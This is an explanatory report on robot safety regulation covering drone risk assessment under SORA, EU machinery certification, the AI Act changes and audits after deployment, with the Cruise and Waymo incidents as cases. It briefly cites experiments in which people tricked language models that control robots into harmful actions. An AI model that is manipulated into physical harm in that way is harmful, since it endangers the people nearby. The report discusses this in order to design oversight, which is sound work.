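After using SORA for nearly four years, operators and national authorities wanted fewer ambiguities and simpler procedures, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in September 2025. In its guidance on crash areas, EASA says the main change to the ground risk assessment is that numbers replace verbal descriptions of population density. Authorities should agree more often on whether an area has "under 500 people per square kilometre" than on whether it is "sparsely populated".

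However, they will agree only if they use similar maps. The consultancy Egis reports that the drone operator FlyingBasket has complained that more detailed maps can inflate the population density and therefore the SAIL. Suppose 40 people live in a hamlet that fits inside one 200-metre square, and nobody else lives in the surrounding square kilometre. On a map with 1-kilometre squares, the density is 40 people per square kilometre, and the 3-metre drone is at SAIL III. On a map with 200-metre squares, the hamlet's density is 1,000 people per square kilometre. SORA uses the highest density, so the same flight is at SAIL V.

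The detailed map correctly shows the danger while the drone is over the hamlet. It overstates the average danger if the drone spends most of the flight over fields, but it shows the operator where to fly instead. The complaint is therefore strongest when the drone has no practical way around the hamlet. EASA suggests a grid size for each maximum height, with 200-metre squares for flights up to about 150 metres, and tells authorities to smooth maps that are too detailed. This should reduce disagreements between authorities, but the hamlet flight would still be at SAIL V.

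Census maps can also underestimate the danger, because they often show shopping and industrial areas as empty when nobody lives there. Authorities may assign these areas a higher density and allow a reduction of more than two classes if the operator shows that few people are present at the time of the flight.

The move from SORA 2.0 to 2.5 is another source of inconsistency. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) keeps both versions in force. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's transition notice, *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), allows new applications under 2.0 until 31 March 2026. Norwegian authorisations last two years, so operators there with similar flights may work under different assessments into 2028.

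EASA also removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements because it considered them disproportionate. It still recommends that operators look for vulnerabilities, particularly above SAIL III. Relying on a recommendation may be reasonable for a farmer with one drone, but it is a weak safeguard for a large fleet, because an attacker could bring down many drones at once. SORA does advise operators of simultaneous flights, such as light shows, to examine failures that could affect several drones.

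Regulators outside the EU have adopted similar methods. A UK version took effect on 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, lists the SORA 2.5 documents among the references in *AusSORA* (2026). This suggests authorities find the method workable, but it doesn't show that drones meet the safety target. Testing whether they do would take about three million comparable flight hours without a death.

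### The American proposal

In the United States, operators must get a waiver or exemption before they fly a drone beyond their sight, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, rules that would make such flights routine. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says qualified operators would no longer need case-by-case waivers.

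The proposal has two tiers, permits and certificates. SkyTrade's *Drone Law Expert Guide* describes permits as faster to obtain and more limited. The training company Pilot Institute says certificated operations would depend on population density. Like SORA, the proposal would therefore grade flights partly by how many people are below. It would handle security differently. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that operators would need cybersecurity policies and that some staff would have to pass federal security checks.

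The most disputed part of the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule is who gives way. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. Aircraft near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas would be exempt. The drone-data company AirData counts nearly 3,100 public comments on the proposal, more than half of them about right of way. GAO found that the FAA had not planned the further steps needed for communication between drones and other aircraft.

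The pilots' objection is understandable, because the rule would shift some of the responsibility for avoiding collisions from drones to the people already using the airspace. A similar rule for delivery robots might require pedestrians without a radio beacon to step aside. It would make the robots cheaper to build, but it would least protect people who didn't know about it or couldn't move quickly.

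The proposal is not yet law. The FAA missed the deadline set by a presidential order. DroneXL (2026) gives that deadline as 1 February 2026, while DLA Piper gives it as 2 April. According to Ryan, the White House's regulatory office received the final rule on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress.

### What ground robots could borrow

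SORA would adapt fairly well to the self-driving delivery truck. The truck's operator could count the people along each route and meet lighter requirements for a fenced industrial estate at night than for a school street in the afternoon. The authority could give credit for driving at quieter hours if the operator provided evidence, and could require the operator to show that the truck can't leave its approved streets. Setting the numbers would require new research, because a truck's danger depends on its path and braking distance rather than the size of a crash site.

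People near a truck also react to it, whereas SORA treats people on the ground as passive. In SORA, they are indoors or outdoors, and a falling drone either hits or misses them. A pedestrian may step into the road because the truck has always stopped before, so an assessor would have to observe how people act around the truck as well as count them.

The method works much less well for a household robot. Three people in a flat of 100 square metres amount to a population density of 30,000 per square kilometre, which falls in the same band as a city centre. The density is the same whether all three are asleep in another room or one is a toddler pulling on the robot's arm. A useful measure would have to include who is within reach, how often they touch the robot, and whether they can move away.

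SORA also focuses on what happens when the crew loses control of the flight, so it is little help with a robot that brings the wrong medicine while every part works as designed. It counts only deaths, but a household robot may cause many burns and broken bones for each death.

Home robots also differ from drones in who can consent to the risk. SORA's targets protect people who aren't involved in the flight, while participants are expected to accept the risk knowingly. In a home, the people most exposed are the robot's users and their families. An adult who buys the robot can accept some risk, but not on behalf of a visitor, and a toddler can't accept any. A scheme for home robots would have to protect users at least as well as strangers.

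## When must an outside body certify a robot before it is sold?

A drone's designer may vouch for the aircraft on flights at the lower SAILs but needs EASA's approval for riskier ones. Product law gives makers of other robots two similar routes to market. Under self-declaration, the maker checks its own machine against the legal requirements and signs a statement that it complies. Under the other route, an outside body certifies the machine before it is sold.

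Outside assessment costs money and delays sales, so it makes sense mainly where a mistake would do serious harm. As an invented example, suppose an examination costs €100,000 and lowers the chance that a design has a dangerous fault from 2 percent to 1 percent. If such a fault would hurt ten people before anyone corrected it, the examination prevents a tenth of an injury per design on average. Many people would think that worth €100,000 if the injuries were fatal, but few would if they were bruises. A company that has spent years on a machine also has a strong motive to conclude that it is safe, and that bias matters more when the machine can kill.

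### The EU's two lists

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers factory arms and humanoids made for work, but not military machines, machines built for temporary laboratory research, or road vehicles such as the delivery truck. It also excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, so a robot vacuum with a wireless connection is outside the regulation. A home humanoid might be too, if authorities decide it is a household appliance.

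Self-declaration is the normal route. The maker assesses the risks, designs the machine to reduce them, and compiles a technical file of drawings, test results and explanations, which it keeps for at least ten years. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Under self-declaration, the mark records only the maker's own claim, not official approval. If an outside body took part, its identification number follows the mark.

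A self-declared machine has to meet the same safety requirements as a certified one, but nobody outside the company has to look at it before the first sale. An authority can demand the technical file and, if necessary to check compliance, the source code of the safety software.

Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For these, makers may need a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. Whether they do depends largely on harmonised standards, which are European standards the Commission has officially listed as a way to meet the law. If a maker follows one, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

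| Place in Annex I | Examples | Who assesses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Vehicle lifts; safety systems with "self-evolving" machine learning | Always a notified body |
| Part B | Portable chainsaws; devices that detect people | The maker, if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and the maker follows them in full; otherwise a notified body |
| Not listed | Industrial robots in general | The maker |

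The last row conflicts with the illustrative ladder. The fenced welding robot could kill somebody, so the ladder would put it at Step 3 and require outside certification. In the EU, however, its maker can declare it safe itself, while a chainsaw maker needs a notified body unless complete standards exist.

The EU's criteria for the lists partly explain the difference. The Commission first judges how serious the danger is, from the probability and severity of harm, the number of people it could affect, how often they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. A seriously dangerous category belongs in Part A if at least one further condition applies:

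- Harmonised standards are missing.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening despite the precautions.
- Makers repeatedly misapply the standards, and inspections haven't fixed this.
- Existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for the new technology.

Other seriously dangerous categories belong in Part B. Outside assessment is strictest where a machine is dangerous and there is no dependable way to make it safe. This is a better rule than certifying every machine that could kill, because an assessor is likely to find less wrong with a familiar design built to a mature standard. But it doesn't justify leaving industrial robots off both lists. Part B would suit them, since their makers could still declare conformity themselves if they followed complete standards.

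The lists can change. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), EU states had to send the Commission accident data by 20 July 2025 and must do so again every five years. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a summary of the group's April 2026 meeting, reports that participants saw gaps in the EU's data and stressed the difference between accidents caused by poor design and by misuse. Five years is a long time to wait for new data on humanoids, which barely have an accident record yet. But the Commission can add a dangerous new technology to Part A without an accident record if there is uncertainty about how to assess it.

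### Which learned systems need an outside assessor?

Two entries in Part A concern AI systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components that a company sells separately, such as a person detector for other makers' robots. The other covers machines with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems". A notified body that examines a humanoid's learned person detector therefore doesn't have to examine its legs, battery or gripper.

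The entries apply to learned models that are supposed to protect people. They don't apply to a model just because it moves the robot.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a detector that keeps learning after sale. It is less clear whether it covers a network that stops changing when its training ends. TR 5469 accepts only this kind of network inside a safety function. Intertek (2025), a testing company, expects the rules to cover such "frozen" networks too. Its *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* says the test is whether a system can adapt its behaviour to new inputs, regardless of when it learned to do so.

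Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain from a broad reading. The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower one, because it requires makers to consider hazards that could arise later from a system's "intended evolution", and a frozen network doesn't evolve. But the broad reading is safer, because freezing a network doesn't correct its blind spots or make them easier to find.

The choice matters most for detectors that robot makers build themselves:

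| Type of person detector | Sold separately | Built into the maker's own robot |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning after sale | Always a notified body | Always a notified body, for the detector only |
| Frozen, under the broad reading | Always a notified body | Always a notified body, for the detector only |
| Frozen, under the narrow reading | A notified body unless the maker fully follows complete standards | The maker |

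Under the narrow reading, a company could avoid outside assessment by building its own frozen detector instead of buying one. The Commission's guide to the regulation could settle whether that reading is correct. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the guide is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that only draft chapters are available so far.

### What does a notified body examine?

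In the most common procedure, EU type-examination, the notified body studies the technical file and a sample machine. If the machine follows harmonised standards, the body tests whether the maker applied them correctly. If not, the body judges whether the maker's own solution meets the legal requirements. A maker can instead have its whole quality system assessed, or have each machine examined individually, which suits one-off designs.

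For a learned safety system, the file must describe its capabilities and limits, its data, and how the maker developed and tested it. The notified body would check several requirements written with such systems in mind:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change the safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
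- The machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the records must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The first requirement is hard for a general-purpose robot to meet, because a task like "do whatever the owner asks" hardly limits what the robot may do. A maker who wants approval for a humanoid has good reason to start with a short list of defined jobs, such as lifting boxes of up to 10 kilograms in a particular aisle.

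Evidence is the harder problem, because a notified body can't run the tens of millions of trials needed to show that a learned detector reaches PL d. It has to judge the maker's argument about which people and conditions the training data covers, what happens when the detector's confidence is low, and what else would stop the robot.

If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for at most five years. If not, it must refuse and give reasons. Buyers may never learn how close the decision was, because the body generally needs the maker's consent to publish its report.

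The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body a commercial reason to be lenient. To limit this conflict, the EU bars the body and its assessors from designing, selling or maintaining the machines they assess, or advising on them. The assessors' pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. The maker must also declare that it hasn't applied to another body for the same approval, but it can still pick the body it expects to be most lenient.

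### What the AI Act still does

The EU's AI Act originally applied its requirements for "high-risk" AI to machinery, in addition to the machinery rules. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, criticized the overlap for creating confusing and tangled requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes most of the overlap by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

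The AI requirements are supposed to return through the machinery regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, under which the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping, and the reporting of serious incidents. Parliament or the EU's member governments can block the Commission's text, so its content is still uncertain.

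| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect, and most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery |
| 20 January 2027 | The machinery regulation applies, including outside assessment for Part A |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in the machinery regulation to apply |

A notified body may therefore have to start assessing learned safety systems about 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. In the meantime, a maker can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, once they exist, to show that its AI meets the machinery rules.

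### Two humanoids

Two warehouse humanoids might have the same 66-kilogram body but use learned models for different jobs. In the first, a learned model plans tasks such as "fetch the blue crate, then clear the aisle", while an ordinary laser scanner and a simple safety controller slow the robot when someone comes near. In the second, a learned vision system detects people and keeps the robot away from them.

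The first humanoid's maker can declare it safe without certification by an outside body, because the robot isn't on either list and its learned model performs no safety function. If the maker buys the laser scanner, the scanner's supplier must follow the Part B rules. The robot's maker must still deal with every hazard, including falls, because the regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over. ISO 25785-1 is unfinished, so the maker has to work out for itself what that means for a two-legged robot.

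The second humanoid needs assessment by a notified body if its vision system keeps learning, or if authorities interpret "self-evolving" broadly. The notified body would examine the vision system and what it relies on, but the maker would still assess the planner and the risk of a fall.

| Question | Learned planner, ordinary scanner | Learned vision protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Does learning perform a safety function? | No | Yes |
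| Must a notified body take part? | No | Yes, unless the vision system is frozen and the narrow reading applies |
| What does that body examine? | Nothing | The vision system |
| Who assesses falls and dangerous tasks? | The maker | The maker |

This result is sensible for collisions, but it doesn't address other hazards. The planner in the first humanoid could stack a heavy crate where it will fall on someone, or combine two chemicals that give off poisonous gas, and the scanner would prevent neither accident. The regulation requires an outside assessment of a learned model that protects people, but not of one whose ordinary work could hurt them.

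The AI Act doesn't close the gap. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A planner that could cause a poisoning might well count as one. But AI in a product is high-risk only if product law also already requires outside assessment, and for the first humanoid it doesn't.

The planner could end up in Part A if the maker's risk assessment relies on it to refuse dangerous orders, because the refusal is then a protective measure and the planner performs a safety function. A maker that wants to avoid a notified body therefore has a reason not to rely on the planner's refusals. This incentive is good if the maker adds a physical safeguard, such as a locked chemical cupboard, but bad if the maker just leaves the hazard out of its assessment.

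### The United States and China

The United States has no general requirement that robots be approved before sale, and the rules depend on the robot's purpose. The Food and Drug Administration reviews surgical robots before hospitals can buy them, but carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Employers bear much of the responsibility for factory robots, since they must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The American robot standards are voluntary, though a customer can require them in a contract.

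The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve household robots before they are sold, but it can act against dangerous products, and makers must report serious defects to it. Federal law does require an outside laboratory to test products made mainly for children 12 or under if a children's safety rule applies to them. A toy robot may therefore need an outside test that a 66-kilogram humanoid for adults doesn't. States can add their own rules. California, for example, requires permits for driverless vehicles, but those permits cover operation on public roads and don't apply to a robot in a kitchen.

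At the end of February 2026, China published a standards system for humanoids and embodied intelligence, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The system is a plan for which standards to write, and no part of it, including safety, binds companies. Chinese national standards bind makers if the government issues them as mandatory. Recommended standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. China also requires certification before sale for products on an official list. Whether a humanoid needs outside approval there depends on that list and on any mandatory standards.

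The plan may still matter commercially. If large buyers and local governments ask for robots that meet the recommended standards, makers will follow those standards even though the law doesn't require it. This would help more with hazards that buyers care about than with risks to visitors and passers-by, who have no part in the purchase.

### Should more robots need a certificate?

Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI. They argue that current robot rules don't suit robots that are highly autonomous or keep learning, because an assessor can't assume that such a robot will keep behaving as it did in the test. They also cite experiments in which people tricked the language models that control robots into harmful actions, and reports that injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. The injury reports are weaker evidence than they seem,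 because workplaces that install robots often speed up the work at the same time, which can also cause injuries.

Perlo and colleagues group the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Certification suits the first two best, because an assessor can measure how hard a robot hits and check where its camera images go. Job losses depend on how many robots companies buy and what they use them for, so examining a single machine would not reveal them. Perlo and colleagues propose other measures for those effects, along with clearer rules on who pays for harm.

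If certification follows risk, as on the illustrative ladder, the sock-sorting arm would need only its maker's declaration, while a humanoid that could kill somebody would need certification by an outside body. That body should also examine the limits on the planner. It can do this without predicting every plan, by checking whether the robot is able to open the chemical cupboard or lift a crate above head height, and requiring a physical restriction if it is.

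**Unfinished standards.** Critics object that existing standards give assessors little to test robots against. For example, ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots that help people outside factories, but ISO wrote its 2014 edition long before vision-language-action models existed. That edition covers personal care robots (mobile servants, devices that assist movement, and machines that carry people). The revision covers service robots in general, but widening the scope doesn't by itself give assessors a way to test a learned planner.

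The delay also affects ordinary machinery. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the Commission was still preparing its first decision to list harmonised standards under the new regulation in April 2026. CECE reports that the Commission plans to carry over the vast majority of the existing standards. EU lawmakers accepted the objection when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly because standards were late.

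A missing standard makes self-declaration less trustworthy too, because the maker has no standard to follow either and has more reason than an outside assessor to overlook a fault. That is why the EU treats missing standards as grounds for outside assessment. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards appear, and an assessor can start from the same material. Two assessors may then reach different verdicts on the same robot, which is a drawback, but each provides a check that self-declaration lacks.

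**Too few assessors.** A notified body needs people who understand both machine safety and learned perception, and robot makers want to hire the same people. Suppose ten qualified teams can each examine four systems a year, so that they have room for 40. If 30 makers each submit one new system and send in a safety update every month, there are 360 updates a year. If reviewing an update takes a tenth as much work as a full examination, the total is

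30 + (360 × 0.1) = 66 examinations' worth of work

That is far more than the teams can do. With two safety updates a year from each maker, the total falls to 36, which the teams can manage. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how updates could take up more of the assessors' time than new robots do. Regulators can save capacity by requiring certification only for systems that could cause serious harm. Lowering the qualifications for assessors would also shorten the queue, but it would defeat the purpose of certification.

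A type-examination certificate covers one approved design, but a maker may want to change a robot's learned model every week. The maker must report changes to the notified body, and any change that may affect compliance needs additional approval. At worst, robots with a detector known to miss people in dark coats might keep working while the corrected version waits for approval.

Good design avoids most of this conflict. If the planner can't alter the safety system, the maker can improve the planner weekly without touching the certified part. For the detector, a scheme should let the maker slow or stop the robots at once and require approval only before they return to full speed. Assessors could also approve a range of changes in advance, together with the tests that each new version must pass. The Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI.

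Advance approval of changes needs firm limits. Under the EU rules, someone who substantially modifies a machine after sale takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, but changes that the original maker "foresaw or planned" don't count as substantial. A vague plan to "improve performance" should not be enough to allow a warehouse humanoid to be used in a hospital.

A notified body also relies on the maker to report changes honestly. The machinery regulation makes changes harder to hide, because a machine must be able to identify its installed safety software and keep evidence of changes to it. Somebody still has to compare the software on robots in use with the version the body approved.

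## What do independent audits and incident reports add once robots are in use?

An independent auditor's jobs include comparing the software on robots in use with the approved version. A certifier examines a product once, before sale, while an auditor examines an organisation repeatedly. The auditor can therefore find problems that a certificate for the delivery truck's brakes doesn't cover, such as that its operator skips inspections when it is short of mechanics, or that staff stopped recording near misses last spring.

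Incident reports are quicker and cheaper than audits, but the company involved usually writes them. A regulator who has only these reports must trust the company to include facts that make it look bad.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor of a robot operator needs several kinds of evidence, because each covers something the others miss.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Original sensor and control logs | What the machine detected and did, including after an accident |
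| Near misses | Dangers that hurt nobody only by luck |
| Interventions | How often people rescue the machine from its own mistakes |
| Software versions | Which model each machine was running, and whether the tests cover it |
| Safety case | Which assumptions the operator relies on |
| Interviews | Why staff acted as they did, and what they left out of the records |

The auditor also needs authority to publish findings and to warn a regulator about an urgent danger without the operator's consent, because otherwise the operator can ignore the warning.

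A safety case remains useful after approval because an auditor can check its assumptions against the logs. Suppose the truck's safety case relies on the earlier estimate that a child runs in front of it once every 1,000 hours, but the logs show an encounter every 400 hours because the operator has added routes past schools. Even though the truck itself hasn't changed, fewer than one in 2,500 encounters can now end in a collision if collisions are to stay below one per million hours. Showing this takes about 7,500 staged encounters without a collision, up from 3,000.

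Logs may also be incomplete. An auditor can estimate how much is missing by comparing them with a record that the operator doesn't control. Suppose the operator's log lists 40 near misses on a street. The city's cameras recorded 10, and 6 of those are also in the log. The log seems to include about 60 percent of near misses, so the true total is roughly

40 × 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 67

This estimate assumes that the log and the cameras miss events independently. If both tend to miss events at night, the true total is higher.

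### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. It hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

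The pullover was meant to make the situation safer. According to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, the company explained that the collision had triggered a move to a minimum-risk condition. Getting out of traffic is sensible after a minor bump, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, before the company briefed its regulators. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision. They planned to rely on a 45-second video to show officials what had happened, so nobody told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about the dragging in those first meetings.

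During Cruise's meeting with NHTSA, the connection was poor, and a Cruise employee paused the crash video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. NHTSA received the full recording about two and a half hours later. DMV officials say the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, while most of the Cruise employees present say they showed all of it. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

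Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but the first report left out the dragging. The paralegal who prepared the ten-day update asked colleagues for news, misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition, and reported that there were no updates. The law firm found no evidence that a lawyer reviewed the update before the paralegal filed it. The dragging first appeared in the 30-day report, after General Motors had urged Cruise to include it.

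The California DMV says another agency told it about the dragging. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, effective immediately (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the department gave Cruise's silence as one of the grounds, because the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

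The financial penalties came later:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, plus at least two years of closer oversight |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000, under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The first fine was the maximum the commission could impose, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The three fines total about $2.1 million. SFist (2024) puts Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million. The suspension was a stronger sanction than the fines because it took the cars off the road 22 days after the crash.

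NHTSA says it discovered the omissions in Cruise's reports by watching original video it had requested. Cruise's own review of the reports failed, as did briefings that relied on officials to spot the problem in a video. An auditor should therefore ask for original recordings before reading the company's summary, and the recordings should continue well past the first impact. The DMV eventually asked for all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian until police told remote staff to disable the car.

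The case also revealed a gap in Cruise's records. Photographs from the scene showed that the car had moved, and more than 100 employees opened the database that held them. But the database couldn't show who had looked at those photographs, so the investigators couldn't establish exactly who knew what.

### School buses with cameras

Outside records can also reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began an investigation in October, after a media report. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* says the school district in Austin, Texas, then sent the agency a letter listing 19 similar incidents. Five happened after Waymo had written to reassure the district about its software updates.

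Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and agreed to a recall in early December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

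Austin's evidence was hard to dispute because it came from cameras on the buses, which Waymo didn't control. The federal investigation began with the Atlanta case, so the recall wasn't due to the cameras alone, but they were essential for checking whether the repair worked. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026 and that they continued after the recall. One involved a bus on a special-needs route.

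The district asked Waymo to stop operating while its school buses were running, and says Waymo refused. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the agency is examining whether the recall was effective.

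In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that none of the incidents caused a collision and that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, doing so better than human drivers. It adds that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year.

Those totals can't show who is safer, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Suppose Waymo's cars met 10,000 stopped buses and illegally passed 20, while human drivers met 5 million and illegally passed 10,000. Both groups would have broken the law once in every 500 encounters. The encounter figures are invented, and a fair comparison would need the real ones.

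### What crash reports leave out

A crash-reporting rule does not cover violations like these because they involve no collision. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, with deadlines that depend on severity. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

NHTSA's settlement with Cruise suggests that regulators need more than incident reports. Cruise had to report how many miles its cars drove, how many cars were operating and whether they had drivers. Without the mileage, a regulator can't tell whether ten crashes happened over a million miles or 100 million. Cruise also had to report traffic violations and summarise software updates that could affect driving.

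Once driverless cars have driven enough miles, researchers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo did this for 56.7 million driverless miles in a peer-reviewed study published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. They used police reports and mileage data to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed in the same cities. Compared with that estimate, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or worse.

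These differences are large, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss them just because Waymo's staff wrote the paper. Outsiders can check the crash counts against the reports NHTSA publishes, but the mileage is harder to verify because it comes from the company. Journal reviewers assess a paper's method but don't normally inspect the logs behind it, so peer review doesn't replace an audit.

The comparison also can't establish much about deaths. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test runs, even 56.7 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, four times the human figure. Cruise, which had less evidence, described the October 2023 crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but a clean record of that length is consistent with a rate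 as high as one injury every 1.7 million miles.

The result of comparing a self-driving car with a human driver in a single crash depends heavily on when the comparison starts. After the Santa Monica collision in January 2026, Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it hit the child. The company's peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour, with more than five times the energy. But the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and a cautious driver might have slowed before she appeared. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are supposed to behave around schools, including whether they obey speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact.

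### Robots away from the road

Nobody could make even these imperfect comparisons for humanoids. Road safety researchers can use decades of police reports, insurance claims and mileage estimates, but there is no comparable public record of how many hours humanoids spend near people, how often someone has to intervene, or how many near misses occur.

American employers must report deaths and severe injuries at work, such as amputations, and makers of consumer products must report serious defects. Both duties can apply to robots, but neither requires a regular count of near misses. A family whose robot drops a pan beside a toddler may never tell anyone. Most robots also don't need an operating permit that a regulator could suspend, as the DMV suspended Cruise's.

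Employees may therefore be the only people who can warn the public before an accident. In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, sued the company. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

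Filing a lawsuit doesn't prove these allegations. The case is also a poor way to find out how safe the robots are, because the court mainly has to decide whether the dismissal was lawful. An auditor with access to the company's impact tests, repair records and staff could check the claims about the robots without having to decide why the company dismissed the employee.

### Who chooses the auditor?

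Access has limited value if the auditor depends on the company it is auditing. After the suspension, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with its regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview the officials who accused Cruise of misleading them, and its assignment did not include the safety of the cars.

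Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also noted that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions in detail but reported nothing about those at General Motors, which was also its client. Smith added that the public version of the technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, was so heavily redacted that readers couldn't learn how many cameras recorded the car's surroundings.

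The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

This doesn't prove that the firm was biased. It had warned that its review was unfinished, and prosecutors credited Cruise with conducting a thorough internal investigation and publishing the findings. A company-funded review can uncover facts that outsiders would struggle to find, but it shouldn't replace an independent one, as it partly did here. According to SFist, the utilities commission declined San Francisco's request for an independent investigation and relied on the law firm's report.

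| Type of review | Who chooses the investigator? | Who pays? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's review of Cruise | Cruise and General Motors | The companies | The public, with technical details removed |
| NTSB investigation of the school-bus cases | The government | The government | The public |
| A better audit for robot operators | The regulator | Operators, through a fixed fee | The regulator in full; the public in summary |

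The last row is a suggestion, under which operators would still pay auditors but couldn't reward lenient ones with more work. However, employees may stop admitting near misses if everything they say reaches a regulator. American aviation reduces this problem by having NASA, which doesn't license pilots, collect confidential safety reports. An auditor of robots could similarly keep names out of routine findings, as long as it had to report urgent dangers immediately.

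Government investigations can also be slow. CBS News reported that the NTSB's investigation of the school-bus cases could take 12 to 14 months, though a preliminary report was due within 30 days. An auditor who visits regularly could check a repair much sooner.

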